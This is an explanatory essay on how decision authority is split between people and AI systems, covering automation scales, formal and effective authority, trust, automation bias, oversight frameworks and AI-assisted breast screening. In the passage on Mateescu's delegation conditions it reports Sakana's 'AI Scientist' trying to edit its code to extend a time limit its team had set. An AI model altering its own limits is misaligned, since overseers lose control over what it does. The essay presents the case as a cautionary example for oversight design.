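# Dividing decision authority between humans and AI systems, and the trust each division requires

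## What decision authority is, and what it means to trust a machine with it

Decision authority is the right to decide what will be done. It includes the power to choose and the power to approve or veto someone else's choice. Officials, doctors, managers and traders hold it through their jobs, and for decades their organisations have been passing parts of it to computers. Software now declines card payments, ranks job applicants and removes social media posts, sometimes without human supervision. Organisations seldom hand over a whole decision at once, so researchers in engineering, economics and psychology have each developed terms for partial handovers.

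A customer asks an online shop to refund $80 for a coat that she says arrived torn. At first, a clerk opens the order, looks at her photograph, thinks of the possible responses (a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement or a refusal), picks one and carries it out. Then the shop installs software that lists the responses for him. A later version narrows the list to two, and the next recommends one. The clerk still carries out the response himself, so a recommendation he ignores has no effect.

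Next the shop adds a button. The software proposes the refund and pays it once the clerk approves, which is the only step a human still performs. The shop then reverses the default, so the software pays after ten minutes unless the clerk stops it. He can still block any refund, but those he doesn't review are now paid instead of held, even if he is only away at lunch. When the shop removes the ten-minute delay, the software pays first and tells him afterwards, when he can only complain or try to get the money back. The shop then cuts back the reports, so the software tells him about a refund only if he asks, later only if its own rules select that refund, and finally never.

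### Levels of automation

This sequence is close to the scale Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. No machine could yet do such work alone, and they wanted some of the benefits of autonomy without waiting for one that could. Most people know the scale from a condensed version published in 2000, which follows with the refund added.

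| Level | What the computer does | What the clerk can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choose among them and act |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Choose among the few and act |
| 4 | Suggests one | Take it or think of another |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Stop the payment in time |
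| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Contest a payment already made |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | Find out by asking |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | Find out if the software reports it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Nothing |

The original version of the ten levels was much more detailed. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-page table that splits a decision into elements: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party. The table assigns each element to the human or the computer and uses arrows to show which waits for which. Its title limits it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users applied the ten levels to whole jobs and whole teams. Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken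 them.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. Getting the options is not clearly a lesser task than selecting one, because whoever gets them can also filter them, and a person who has no other way of learning what was possible then chooses only from what is left. At level 3, the clerk picks between a partial refund and a refusal, and never sees that the shop's policy also allows a replacement. Johnson and colleagues also point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. A car that can follow an empty road but cannot cope with traffic is semi-autonomous at driving but fully autonomous at following empty roads.

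The objection is strongest at the lower end of the scale, where the computer shapes the choice and the human makes it. The order is easier to defend between levels 5 and 7. A person whose approval is required has more power over the outcome than one who has ten minutes to veto the action, who in turn has more than one who is told about it later.

The condensed version came from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper's larger change was to rate four functions separately (gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting) instead of giving the whole system one grade. The shop's software might collect the order history and photographs with no human help, estimate the chance of fraud with very little, recommend a response at level 4, and make the payment automatically once the clerk has chosen. Another shop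 might have its clerks collect the evidence by hand and let the software choose. With a single grade, both shops would fall in the middle of the scale, and the grade would not show which functions each had automated.

Johnson and colleagues give the revision limited credit because it shows that the functions differ but includes little about how they depend on each other. That dependence matters for authority. If the software that gathers the evidence drops the customer's second photograph, the clerk's complete freedom to choose is worth much less than its grade suggests.

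People outside engineering mostly use three terms instead. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot act without their approval, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene in the individual case. These correspond roughly to levels up to 5, levels 6 and 7, and levels above 7, although a level-7 supervisor who learns of a payment only after it has gone is barely "on the loop".

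The labels leave out most of what the longer scales record. They don't specify who drew up the options, how many cases an hour the person handles, or whether anyone has ever refused one. Writers also disagree about who leads under a given label. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) uses "human in the loop" for arrangements where the AI does the task and asks a person for suggestions or confirmation, and "machine in the loop" for those where the person does the task and the AI helps. Its survey covered 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a partner. Respondents mostly wanted the human to lead with AI assistance, and no task averaged a preference for full automation. The survey is weak evidence of what people want now, because it dates from 2019 and had about five American crowdworkers per task. But it shows that a firm promising "a human in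 the loop" may be promising the arrangement its customers like less.

### Who decides on paper and who decides in fact

Process autonomy is how much of a task a system carries out without human involvement. People easily confuse it with authority because the word "autonomy" covers both. Johnson and colleagues separate self-sufficiency (doing without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Refund software at level 5 may do all the work on every claim and still have no authority, since nothing happens until the clerk presses the button. It is just as common for a system to have authority while doing little work. For example, a one-line rule that rejects any claim made after thirty days does almost no work but decides those claims.

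Shneiderman (2020) builds on a similar separation. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and urges designers to aim high on both, whereas the usual scale treats a gain in one as a loss in the other. For refunds, software might handle claims from end to end while a manager sets the spending cap, watches the totals and can halt the software at any moment. This gives the manager real control over the policy, but the customer with the torn coat may care more about whether anybody could have changed the answer in her case.

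A third matter is accountability, meaning who must explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences. The levels don't settle who that is. David Kaber of North Carolina State University, whose paper EE World described in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, lists among the criticisms of such scales that they "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". A shop that runs its refunds at level 10 still owes the customer an explanation and her money, and a clerk there may have to answer for approvals he had very little real control over.

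Economists studied the last problem long before it arose with AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which is more clearly called "effective authority". Shareholders formally control a board, but in practice the board follows its executives, who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. This happens because subordinates often have more information. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their interests don't conflict too much, she does better to accept his proposal than to guess.

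Their model makes this exact. The superior learns the facts of a case with probability *E*, and learning them costs her effort *g(E)*. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*. If she knows the facts, she picks the option she likes best, worth *B* to her. If she does not know them and he does, she approves his favourite, worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests match hers. Her expected payoff is

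*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

and the subordinate's choice goes through in a share *(1 − E)e* of all cases. Put software in his place. If a supervisor really looks into 5% of refunds, and the software has a proposal ready in 98%, then the software's judgment settles 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, of them. Her name is on every one.

The model also predicts how much she will investigate. She stops when the burden of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is *(1 − αe)B*. When *α* and *e* are both 0.5, knowing the facts for herself is worth three quarters of *B*. When both are 0.95, it is worth about a tenth. So as the software improves, she sensibly investigates less, and effective authority shifts to it without anyone deciding that it should. Overload and urgency have the same effect. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside examiners of a doctoral thesis, who usually have to accept it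 if they get involved only once the document is finished.

Parts of the theory don't apply well to machines. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving up formal authority can help because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects, but refund software works the same way even when a clerk overrules it. The model also assumes that the superior knows *α*, whereas a shop with newly installed software has to guess how closely the software's choices match what the shop wants. If the guess is too generous, the shop stops looking into refunds itself too early.

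### Trust, and what would justify it

That guess is a matter of trust, meaning a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system for a given purpose. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, instead defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review notes that others define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses a definition based on willingness to accept a system's suggestions and decisions. Willingness suits institutions better, since a shop can have a policy of relying on software without having an attitude toward it.

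Lee and See's main distinction is between trust and reliance, which is a behaviour. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, while a clerk with four hundred claims to clear by noon may rely on software he does not trust. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence that approvers trust the system.

Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of whoever operates it, that justify relying on it. When trust exceeds trustworthiness, people misuse the system, and when it falls short, they leave a good system unused. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

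Calibrated reliance means relying on a system where it is dependable and not where it is not. This takes more than matching one's trust to the system's average accuracy. Suppose the refund software is right about 99% of lost parcels and 70% of damaged goods, and three claims in four concern lost parcels, so its overall accuracy is about 92%. A clerk who trusts it at 92% on every claim will check too many claims for lost parcels and too few for damaged goods. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust follows differences in the system's ability between functions and over time.

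Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For the shop, performance is the software's record on past claims, process is how it arrives at an answer, and purpose is whether the shop uses it for what its makers intended. A program built to detect stolen cards may have a superb record and still be unsuited to assessing a torn seam. Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile, they argue, and trust based only on a record is especially so, because the record covers only the kinds of case that have already come up.

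People who distrust automation in general are not necessarily good at judging how far to trust a particular system. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7%. The result surprised researchers. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. This is only one finding, but it counts against choosing reviewers for their scepticism.

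The discussion so far concerns the party that relies on the software. The customer never chose to rely on it, so her interest is in whether the allocation of authority is legitimate. It is legitimate if someone entitled to make it did so, within the law, for reasons that the people affected can examine and challenge. The shop's owner is entitled to let software refuse claims, but a temporary worker who switches on automatic refusals to clear a backlog is not, however accurate the software is.

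An allocation of decision authority is auditable if an outsider can establish from its records what was decided, who or what made the decision, and on what basis. A log showing that one clerk approved 4,000 refunds in an afternoon fails this test because it records the clerk, who had formal authority, but not the software that had effective authority.

Decision authority is revisable if someone can, in practice, correct single decisions and also narrow or withdraw the authority itself. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without asking and the superior can step in afterwards at a cost. She will step in only when the mistake costs her more than reversing it. If recovering a payment costs the shop $40, wrong refunds of $30 will stand, even if the shop's policy says they can be reversed. Withdrawing the software's authority altogether costs far more,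 especially if the clerks who used to do the work have left.

A trust condition is something that someone must show or put in place before a system can justifiably receive a given amount of authority. For the refund software, it might be a tested error rate on damage claims or an appeals desk staffed by people who can reverse the software's decisions.

### The work that remains for people

Many such conditions require a person to check the machine, and psychologists have long had reasons to doubt that people do this well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It produces errors of commission, when someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine followed it, although the same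 pilots said in interviews that they would never respond to such an alert that way. Reviewers' sincere claims that they judge independently are therefore weak evidence that they do.

Automation bias differs from the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a superior approves because she lacks information and is right to do so given what she knows. A reviewer with automation bias approves despite having contrary evidence in front of him. Both appear in the records as a long run of approvals.

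*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) traces the problem to the job that automation leaves for the human operator. In process plants and on flight decks, designers regarded operators as unreliable and tried to remove them. The designers automated what they could and left operators an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, along with the duty of watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

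An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after months of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Yet he will have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, since people easily recall only what they use often. Operators of manual plants would come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

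Watching a machine is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

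Bainbridge's most serious irony concerns checking the machine's decisions, where she concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." The plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, working faster and taking more into account, yet the operator must now confirm that the computer has decided well. He cannot follow the computation in real time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, his sense of what looks acceptable is a poor standard.

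Handling refunds is more forgiving than running a chemical plant, because nothing oscillates and a clerk can usually put a hard claim aside for an hour. Some outputs are also much easier to check than to produce, as when anyone can compare a refund with the price on the receipt. But the rest of the argument transfers well enough. Once the software takes the easy claims, the clerk sees only disputed ones and loses the regular practice from which he learned what an ordinary claim looks like. Her point about checking may apply even more strongly to systems that learn from examples, because she assumed a computer following fully specified rules, and a reviewer of a learned system often has no such rules to check against.

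Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously. Where a person must check the details of a decision, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. All of these cost money. She thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, might need the most spending on training, but few buyers of automation budget that way.

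### When checking every output pays

Review has a price, and whether it is worth paying depends on a short sum. Checking every output pays if

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

is greater than the cost of a review plus the cost of wrong overrides, the cases where the reviewer changes an answer that was right.

Suppose a firm uses software to pay suppliers' invoices, and each wrong payment costs it $10,000. Reviewers catch half of the errors, but each review costs $20, and reviewers wrongly override 1% of correct outputs, at $1,000 each time. If the software errs in 2% of cases, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100. It costs an average of $20 plus 0.98 × 0.01 × $1,000, or just under $30, so checking every invoice is worthwhile. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, the average saving falls to $10 while the cost stays at about $30, so the firm loses about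 $20 on each invoice it checks. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.6%.

Better reviewers can make full review worthwhile only if errors are common enough. At the 2% error rate, they need to catch only 15% of the errors to break even. At 0.2%, even a reviewer who caught every error would bring in $20 for the same $30. If Bainbridge is right that attention declines when there is almost nothing to find, the share of errors caught will probably also fall as the software improves.

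Escalation, in which the system passes a case to a human under a stated rule, can be worthwhile even at the low error rate. Suppose the firm handles 100,000 invoices, 200 of them wrong, and a rule picks out 5,000 unusual ones that contain half of the errors. The error rate among those 5,000 is 2%, which makes review worth its cost again. No human reviews the other 95,000, which contain the remaining 100 errors.

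The firm should still check some of those at random, although each check is a loss in the sum. Without these checks, nobody would know whether the error rate was still 0.2%. The firm could also plant a few false invoices to see how many errors the reviewers catch. Any planted errors have to be few, because Bainbridge warned that people would stop trusting a system if its failure rate were artificially raised to keep them alert.

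Some considerations, such as rights, do not fit into the calculation. If the decision is whether a family keeps its housing benefit, the law may entitle the family to a hearing or a reasoned answer from an official, and the family does not lose that entitlement when the error rate falls below 0.6%. The calculation adds up costs to whoever runs the system, so wrongly refusing a claimant may count as a saving.

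Rare disasters are another difficulty, mostly because nobody can measure their rate in time to act on it. If one invoice in 100,000 causes a $50 million loss, that adds $500 to the expected cost of each unreviewed invoice. Reviewing every invoice would then save many times what it costs if reviewers caught half of these cases. But a firm that has processed 10,000 invoices without a disaster has learned very little about the rate, which could still be as high as three in 10,000 by the usual 95% confidence bound.

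The sum also doesn't account for errors that occur together. Two hundred wrong payments cost $2 million whether they happen over a year or in one morning after a faulty update, but the firm may survive only the slower loss. Reviewers can also miss the same errors. If two people each miss half of the errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss about a quarter of them. Independence means that the second person is no more likely to miss the errors the first missed than any others. But if both check the same well-forged invoice that got past the software, the second review may add $20 in cost without making detection more likely.

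## Proposals for matching safeguards to the authority handed over

The invoice firm can calculate when to stop checking every payment, but not which other safeguards it then needs. The calculation also leaves out the suppliers, who may want to know why software decides whether they get paid. Several researchers have proposed general safeguards that should be in place before a machine receives a given amount of authority. These proposals are mostly conceptual, and few are backed by data.

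### Engin's three dimensions

One of the most detailed proposals is *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025, revised March 2026), by Zeynep Engin of University College London. It describes any division of work between people and AI by its position on three scales: decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. Transparency, fairness and similar considerations bear on where a system should sit on these scales, but are not scales themselves.

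Engin puts medical diagnosis towards the human end of the scale of decision authority because doctors usually keep the final say. Content curation is in the middle, where people and software often share authority, and automated trading is near the machine end. A system's position depends on how it is used, so the same language model has very little authority when a researcher asks it for background and a good deal when a platform lets it remove posts.

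Systems can move down the scales as well as up. Hospitals, for example, often scaled back automated alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after staff grew tired of the alarms. A system can also move on one scale but not another. Many banks let fraud detection run with little human involvement but limit what it may decide. Engin attributes this to competition, which pushes autonomy up, and regulation, which holds authority down. She considers a main use of the framework to be finding such mismatches, especially systems that have authority when nobody is clearly accountable for them.

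### Four points where old safeguards stop working

Engin claims that at certain points along the scales, an organisation needs a different kind of safeguard rather than more of the old kind. She names four main points where this happens.

**From checking every output to sampling.** A tax office may start by having inspectors check every assessment its software makes, then switch to checking a sample when there are too many. If 300 randomly chosen assessments contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 1%. But if farmers file one return in a hundred, the sample contains only about three of their returns, and the software could be getting most farmers' assessments wrong. Engin therefore asks for a valid sampling method along with performance benchmarks that justify selective checking, triggers that send unusual cases to full review, and regular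 adjustment of how much the office samples. She ties the switch to sampling to volume, although the invoice calculation shows that full review can stop being worth its cost long before it becomes impossible.

**From understanding the process to validating outcomes.** Some courts use software to advise judges. If the program adds points for each previous conviction, a judge can follow every step. She cannot do that with a statistical model that combines hundreds of factors, so her trust has to rest on results. Engin's substitutes for understanding the process include validation of outcomes, audits for bias, and counterfactual tests, which change one fact in a case to see whether the answer changes. Outcomes are hard to validate in court because, if a judge detains a defendant whom the software rated dangerous, nobody finds out what he would have done if released.

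A hospital program might first look up drug interactions, later recommend a treatment, and eventually decide some standard cases by itself. Engin argues that by that last stage, the hospital needs clear limits on which cases the program may decide, a reliable way to detect exceptions, regular audits, and people who can intervene effectively.

**From single systems to interacting ones.** Engin's example is a city where separate systems for transport, energy and emergency services begin to coordinate. Suppose the traffic system diverts cars from an accident onto the street the emergency system has chosen for the ambulance. Both systems have worked as designed, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem. The city has to test them together, monitor how they interact, and decide in advance who is responsible for results that no single system produced.

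Engin argues that a position on these scales is a governance choice, not a stage of progress. Technical ability limits how much authority a machine could exercise, but organisations, regulators and the public determine how much it does exercise. She warns that governance writers who borrow the technology sector's vocabulary, in which more autonomy is the natural next step, risk "normalising a trajectory rather than evaluating it." If she is right, a hospital that keeps doctors in charge of every diagnosis is not necessarily behind one that doesn't. Her own paper is not always consistent with this view, since it describes AI systems as evolving from tools to partners and calls the positions with the most machine authority "advanced".

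### Mateescu's conditions for delegating to an agent

Engin writes mainly for organisations and regulators. Mateescu's workshop paper *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, published in September 2026, starts from a person who lets an AI agent act on her behalf. An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, often by operating other software. Mateescu proposes five conditions that make such delegation legitimate, described below for someone whose agent buys train tickets for her work trips.

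| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | She chooses what to hand over and can take it back | A default setting let the agent buy tickets before she had agreed to it |
| Bounded scope | The agent's authority has clear limits, such as a spending cap | The agent starts booking hotels as well |
| Intelligible oversight | She can reconstruct what it did and why | The log lists forty steps but gives no reason for the 5 a.m. train |
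| Contestability | She can stop, change or reverse what it does | She first sees the ticket when it is no longer refundable |
| Preserved human capacities | She keeps enough practice to supervise and judge | After a year she can't tell whether a fare is reasonable |

A limit on an AI agent works only if the agent can't change it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes Sakana AI's test of its "AI Scientist", a system meant to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit the team had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster.

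Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue that a person can intervene effectively only if she knows what the system can and can't do, sees enough of what it is doing, and has real control over it. A pause button, for example, doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. This is another reason to be careful with checklists. Mateescu lists activity logs and override mechanisms as possible indicators of legitimate delegation, but an agent could have both while its user can't use either effectively and, like the refund clerk, may still take the blame.

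The fifth condition is the most unusual and has the weakest evidence. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people by Gerlich, which found that frequent users of AI tools handed over more of their thinking and did worse on critical thinking. The survey did not study agents, as Mateescu acknowledges, and people who think less critically may use AI more. Practising a task to meet the condition also uses up some of the time saved by delegating it. Losing the ability to compare train fares seems minor, but a doctor losing the ability to read scans is much more serious, and the condition doesn't specify which skills are worth the time to maintain.

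Mateescu's worked example is Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which can book restaurants and buy tickets in the background. He finds that users start each task themselves and that the tasks have boundaries. He also describes what users would need for oversight and contestability, but does not establish whether Copilot provides it.

### Laux's principles for fallible overseers

Both frameworks rely on people to supervise the machine. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that these people will often fail because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He borrows a remedy from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for instance through regular elections and independent courts. Laux applies this idea to anyone who oversees AI, whether they help make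 the original decision, like a tax inspector approving an assessment, or review it afterwards, like an auditor.

He derives six principles. *Justification* would have the tax office show that its inspectors can do the job, ideally with experiments on how well they work with the software. Under *periodical mandates*, outside auditors rotate, so that none goes easy on a client to win the next contract. *Collective decisions* spread a judgment over several people. Under *limited competence of institutions*, no oversight body should be able to expand its legal powers unchecked. *Justiciability and accountability* let taxpayers appeal and go to court. *Transparency* means that the office discloses how oversight works and how well it performs, including whether a human is really involved.

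The principles can conflict. An auditor who rotates out after two years takes her experience with her. Groups don't always improve accuracy. If three inspectors make their mistakes independently and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But on a type of case where each is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 35% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, voting doesn't change their accuracy. Two inspectors cannot form a majority when they disagree, and Laux thinks two are almost always too few to improve on individual judgment.

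Laux expects his principles to improve incentives more than competence, and he marks several of the effects on competence as uncertain. That seems right, because rotation and appeals can stop an inspector from approving assessments to please his manager, but they don't help him follow a calculation that is too complex for him, the problem Bainbridge described. Experiments help only if people agree on what a good result is, and Laux notes that agreement is easier to reach on deaths and injuries than on fairness.

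### Being right and being entitled

Suppose the tax office does all of this and its software turns out to be fairer and more accurate than its inspectors. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that this would still not settle whether the people who control the software are entitled to the power it gives them. They adopt the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how they exercise it, and to what ends. Legitimacy concerns who exercises power, whereas accuracy, efficiency and fairness concern how they exercise it.

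Their main example is a friend who is bad with money. Even if you care about her and would make better decisions about her finances than she does, you aren't entitled to make them. Public acceptance doesn't entitle anyone to decide for others either, because the public can be mistaken. People regarded Volkswagen and Enron as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated decisions, which look objective, are often secret, and soon become part of everyday life.

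Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with new power, so their argument doesn't make all automation suspect. They assume that existing legitimate powers need no fresh approval, and a tax office already has its powers by law. But if a contractor's engineers choose how suspicious a return must look before the software refuses a deduction, the contractor gains power over taxpayers that no legislature gave it. They make this point about Northpointe, the private company behind COMPAS, whose risk scores for defendants gave the company influence over who stays in jail before trial.

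They consider three ways to legitimate such power. *Consent* works only if people understand what they are agreeing to and have a reasonable alternative. This rules it out for most high-stakes uses, since a defendant, for example, can't choose another court. *Public reason* requires justifications that no reasonable person would reject. That may work for basic rights, but reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to avoid releasing a dangerous one. They are most hopeful about *democratic authorisation*, in which a legislature or regulator decides who may hold the power and within what limits, and experts handle the technical details. In insurance, for example, the law already sets the conditions for selling policies, and insurers set the premiums. Real democracies give some people far more influence than others, so the paper treats the resulting legitimacy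 as a matter of degree.

Some philosophers reject the starting point and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends better than any feasible alternative. This view is hard to accept for your friend's savings but more plausible for ambulance dispatch, where most callers would care more about how fast the ambulance arrives than whether the algorithm was properly authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt can accommodate part of this view, because they accept that using illegitimate power is sometimes permissible overall. For example, apartheid South Africa had an illegitimate government, but it was still right to enforce its law against murder.

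Their distinction creates difficulties for the other proposals. Of Mateescu's five conditions, authorization comes closest to addressing who is entitled to give authority, and it concerns the person who delegates. Someone who delegates buying their own train tickets is also the person most affected. But an employer could satisfy all five conditions when handing hiring to an agent, even though the applicants never agreed. Engin separates trust from trustworthiness, but her thresholds depend partly on the attitudes of the people involved, so a popular system could gain authority that nobody was entitled to give it.

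### Can anyone measure the dimensions?

Engin acknowledges that no study has followed real deployments over time to see whether safeguards fail where she predicts, and that her scales have no validated measures. Her chart places healthcare near the human end and social media near the machine end for both authority and autonomy, but she labels it as an illustration.

In the companion paper *Towards Adaptive Categories* (2025), Engin and the statistician David Hand reply that economists also had to construct GDP from many components, and governments rely on it anyway. For a hospital, they suggest tracking how often clinicians override the software, as a sign of how much authority it actually has. The override rate is worth recording but easy to misread. Imagine two hospitals where clinicians override 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. In one, the software made 20 errors and the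 clinicians caught them all. In the other, it made 100 and they caught only a fifth. To tell these situations apart, hospitals need cases where the correct answer is known, which they can get by having independent experts re-examine a sample or by planting errors.

Engin calls the three dimensions independent in theory but grants that they often move together in practice. That is acceptable because they can still differ. The thirty-day refund rule, for example, has authority but does almost no work. A more serious problem is that the scale of decision authority seems to measure two things. Engin defines authority as a legitimate entitlement to decide, while Engin and Hand say that an advisory tool has gained authority if clinicians rarely override it. Such a tool sits at the human end of the scale by entitlement but may sit close to the machine end by influence. A single position can't record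 both, so it hides the gap between formal and effective authority that an overseer most needs to see.

The accountability scale has a similar problem. In Engin's diagram it runs from human-dominant to AI-dominant, but in her text responsibility mostly spreads among developers, hospitals, regulators and clinicians, all of them people or organisations. Software can't pay compensation or lose a licence. None of her four main thresholds lies on this scale alone, so the framework has no specific warning for the point where so many parties share responsibility that nobody is held accountable.

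### Where a regulator draws the line

An inspector can't use a position on a continuum to decide whether a hospital broke a rule. Engin's thresholds have no numbers and vary between fields, so a company could always argue that it was still just below a threshold.

Engin replies that categories set the baseline and dimensions refine it. She would keep the EU AI Act's risk tiers, which carry fixed duties, but distinguish between systems in the same tier. For example, diagnostic and recruitment software are both classed as high-risk. Diagnostic software does much of the analysis alone, while doctors keep the decision. Recruitment software follows narrower criteria but has more influence over who gets through. A regulator could therefore put more weight on monitoring how the diagnostic tool runs and, for the recruitment tool, on checking whom it rejects.

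Engin and Hand add that categories often rest on continuous measurements. Doctors call a patient overweight at a body mass index of 25 and obese at 30, and they could move those thresholds if the evidence changed. Under a similar scheme for AI, companies would lose the assurance that their system is permanently low-risk, but they would know the current thresholds and how regulators may revise them. The analogy is good, except that body mass index is calculated from standard units and authority has no such unit yet. Much of the evidence for moving a threshold would also come from the companies it restricts, since they hold the override logs. Until someone develops better measures, regulators will have to rely almost entirely on the categories.

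Some limits on AI authority might be permanent. Engin and Hand's *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) argues that certain governance functions must stay with humans however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it. In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) propose "non-delegable junctures", fixed points in expert work where a human must decide. When researchers sort interviews into categories, for example, an agent may suggest a category, but the software will not continue until a human accepts, changes or rejects it. This is more reliable than counting on a supervisor to stay alert, because it guarantees that a person makes a recorded decision, although not that the person thinks about it. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested the design with practitioners.

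### Claims that cases could refute

A simple check of Engin's ordering of diagnosis, curation and trading is how often doctors depart from the software's recommendations. If they hardly ever do, diagnosis is closer to trading than she suggests, at least in effective authority. Her thresholds also imply that failures should be more common where an organisation has changed how it uses a system but kept its old safeguards, such as a tax office that stops checking every assessment and never sets up proper sampling. If failures are just as common elsewhere, or if organisations that did change their safeguards fail as often, the thresholds are convenient labels but don't predict failures.

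Her claim that position is a choice implies that organisations can take authority back. The sepsis alerts are some evidence that they can. It would count against her claim if most organisations couldn't take authority back, or did so only when a court or a scandal forced them to.

Researchers could test Mateescu's worry about lost capacities by comparing how well people work without the system before they adopt it and again some months later. Laux's analysis suggests that fixing overseers' incentives should improve their work more reliably than extra training.

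No case can refute the moral claim that accuracy doesn't create a right to decide, but cases can test the related practical claim that people will keep objecting to an accurate system if nobody with the right to put it in charge did so. If complaints usually stop once the errors stop, the right to decide matters less in practice than Stone and Mittelstadt suggest, though they could fairly answer that an absence of complaints is evidence only that people accept the system.

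## Diagnosis: AI in breast screening and eye screening

Doctors usually make the final decision on a diagnosis, but screening programmes have handed parts of the work to AI in two ways. In a large Swedish trial, software decided how many radiologists would look at each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the radiologists decided whether she needed more tests. In American eye screening for people with diabetes, software reads the photographs and gives the result without an eye specialist looking at them.

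### How many radiologists look

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes about twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

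The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could pick out the women who need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four Swedish sites to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI. The women learned about the trial from their invitation letters, and 172 opted out.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologists switched on these marks after reading the images without them. They then cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests, or sent the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. They were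 instructed to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The AI could not clear or recall anyone, but it decided whether a mammogram got one reader or two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that 3,800 of the 53,043 women in the AI group (7.2%) scored 10 and had two readers. Another 368 got no score, mostly because the software failed, and had ordinary double reading. That leaves about 48,900 women (92%) who had one reader instead of two because of their score. No human approved that choice case by case, although a radiologist who was unsure could still send a mammogram to the meeting.

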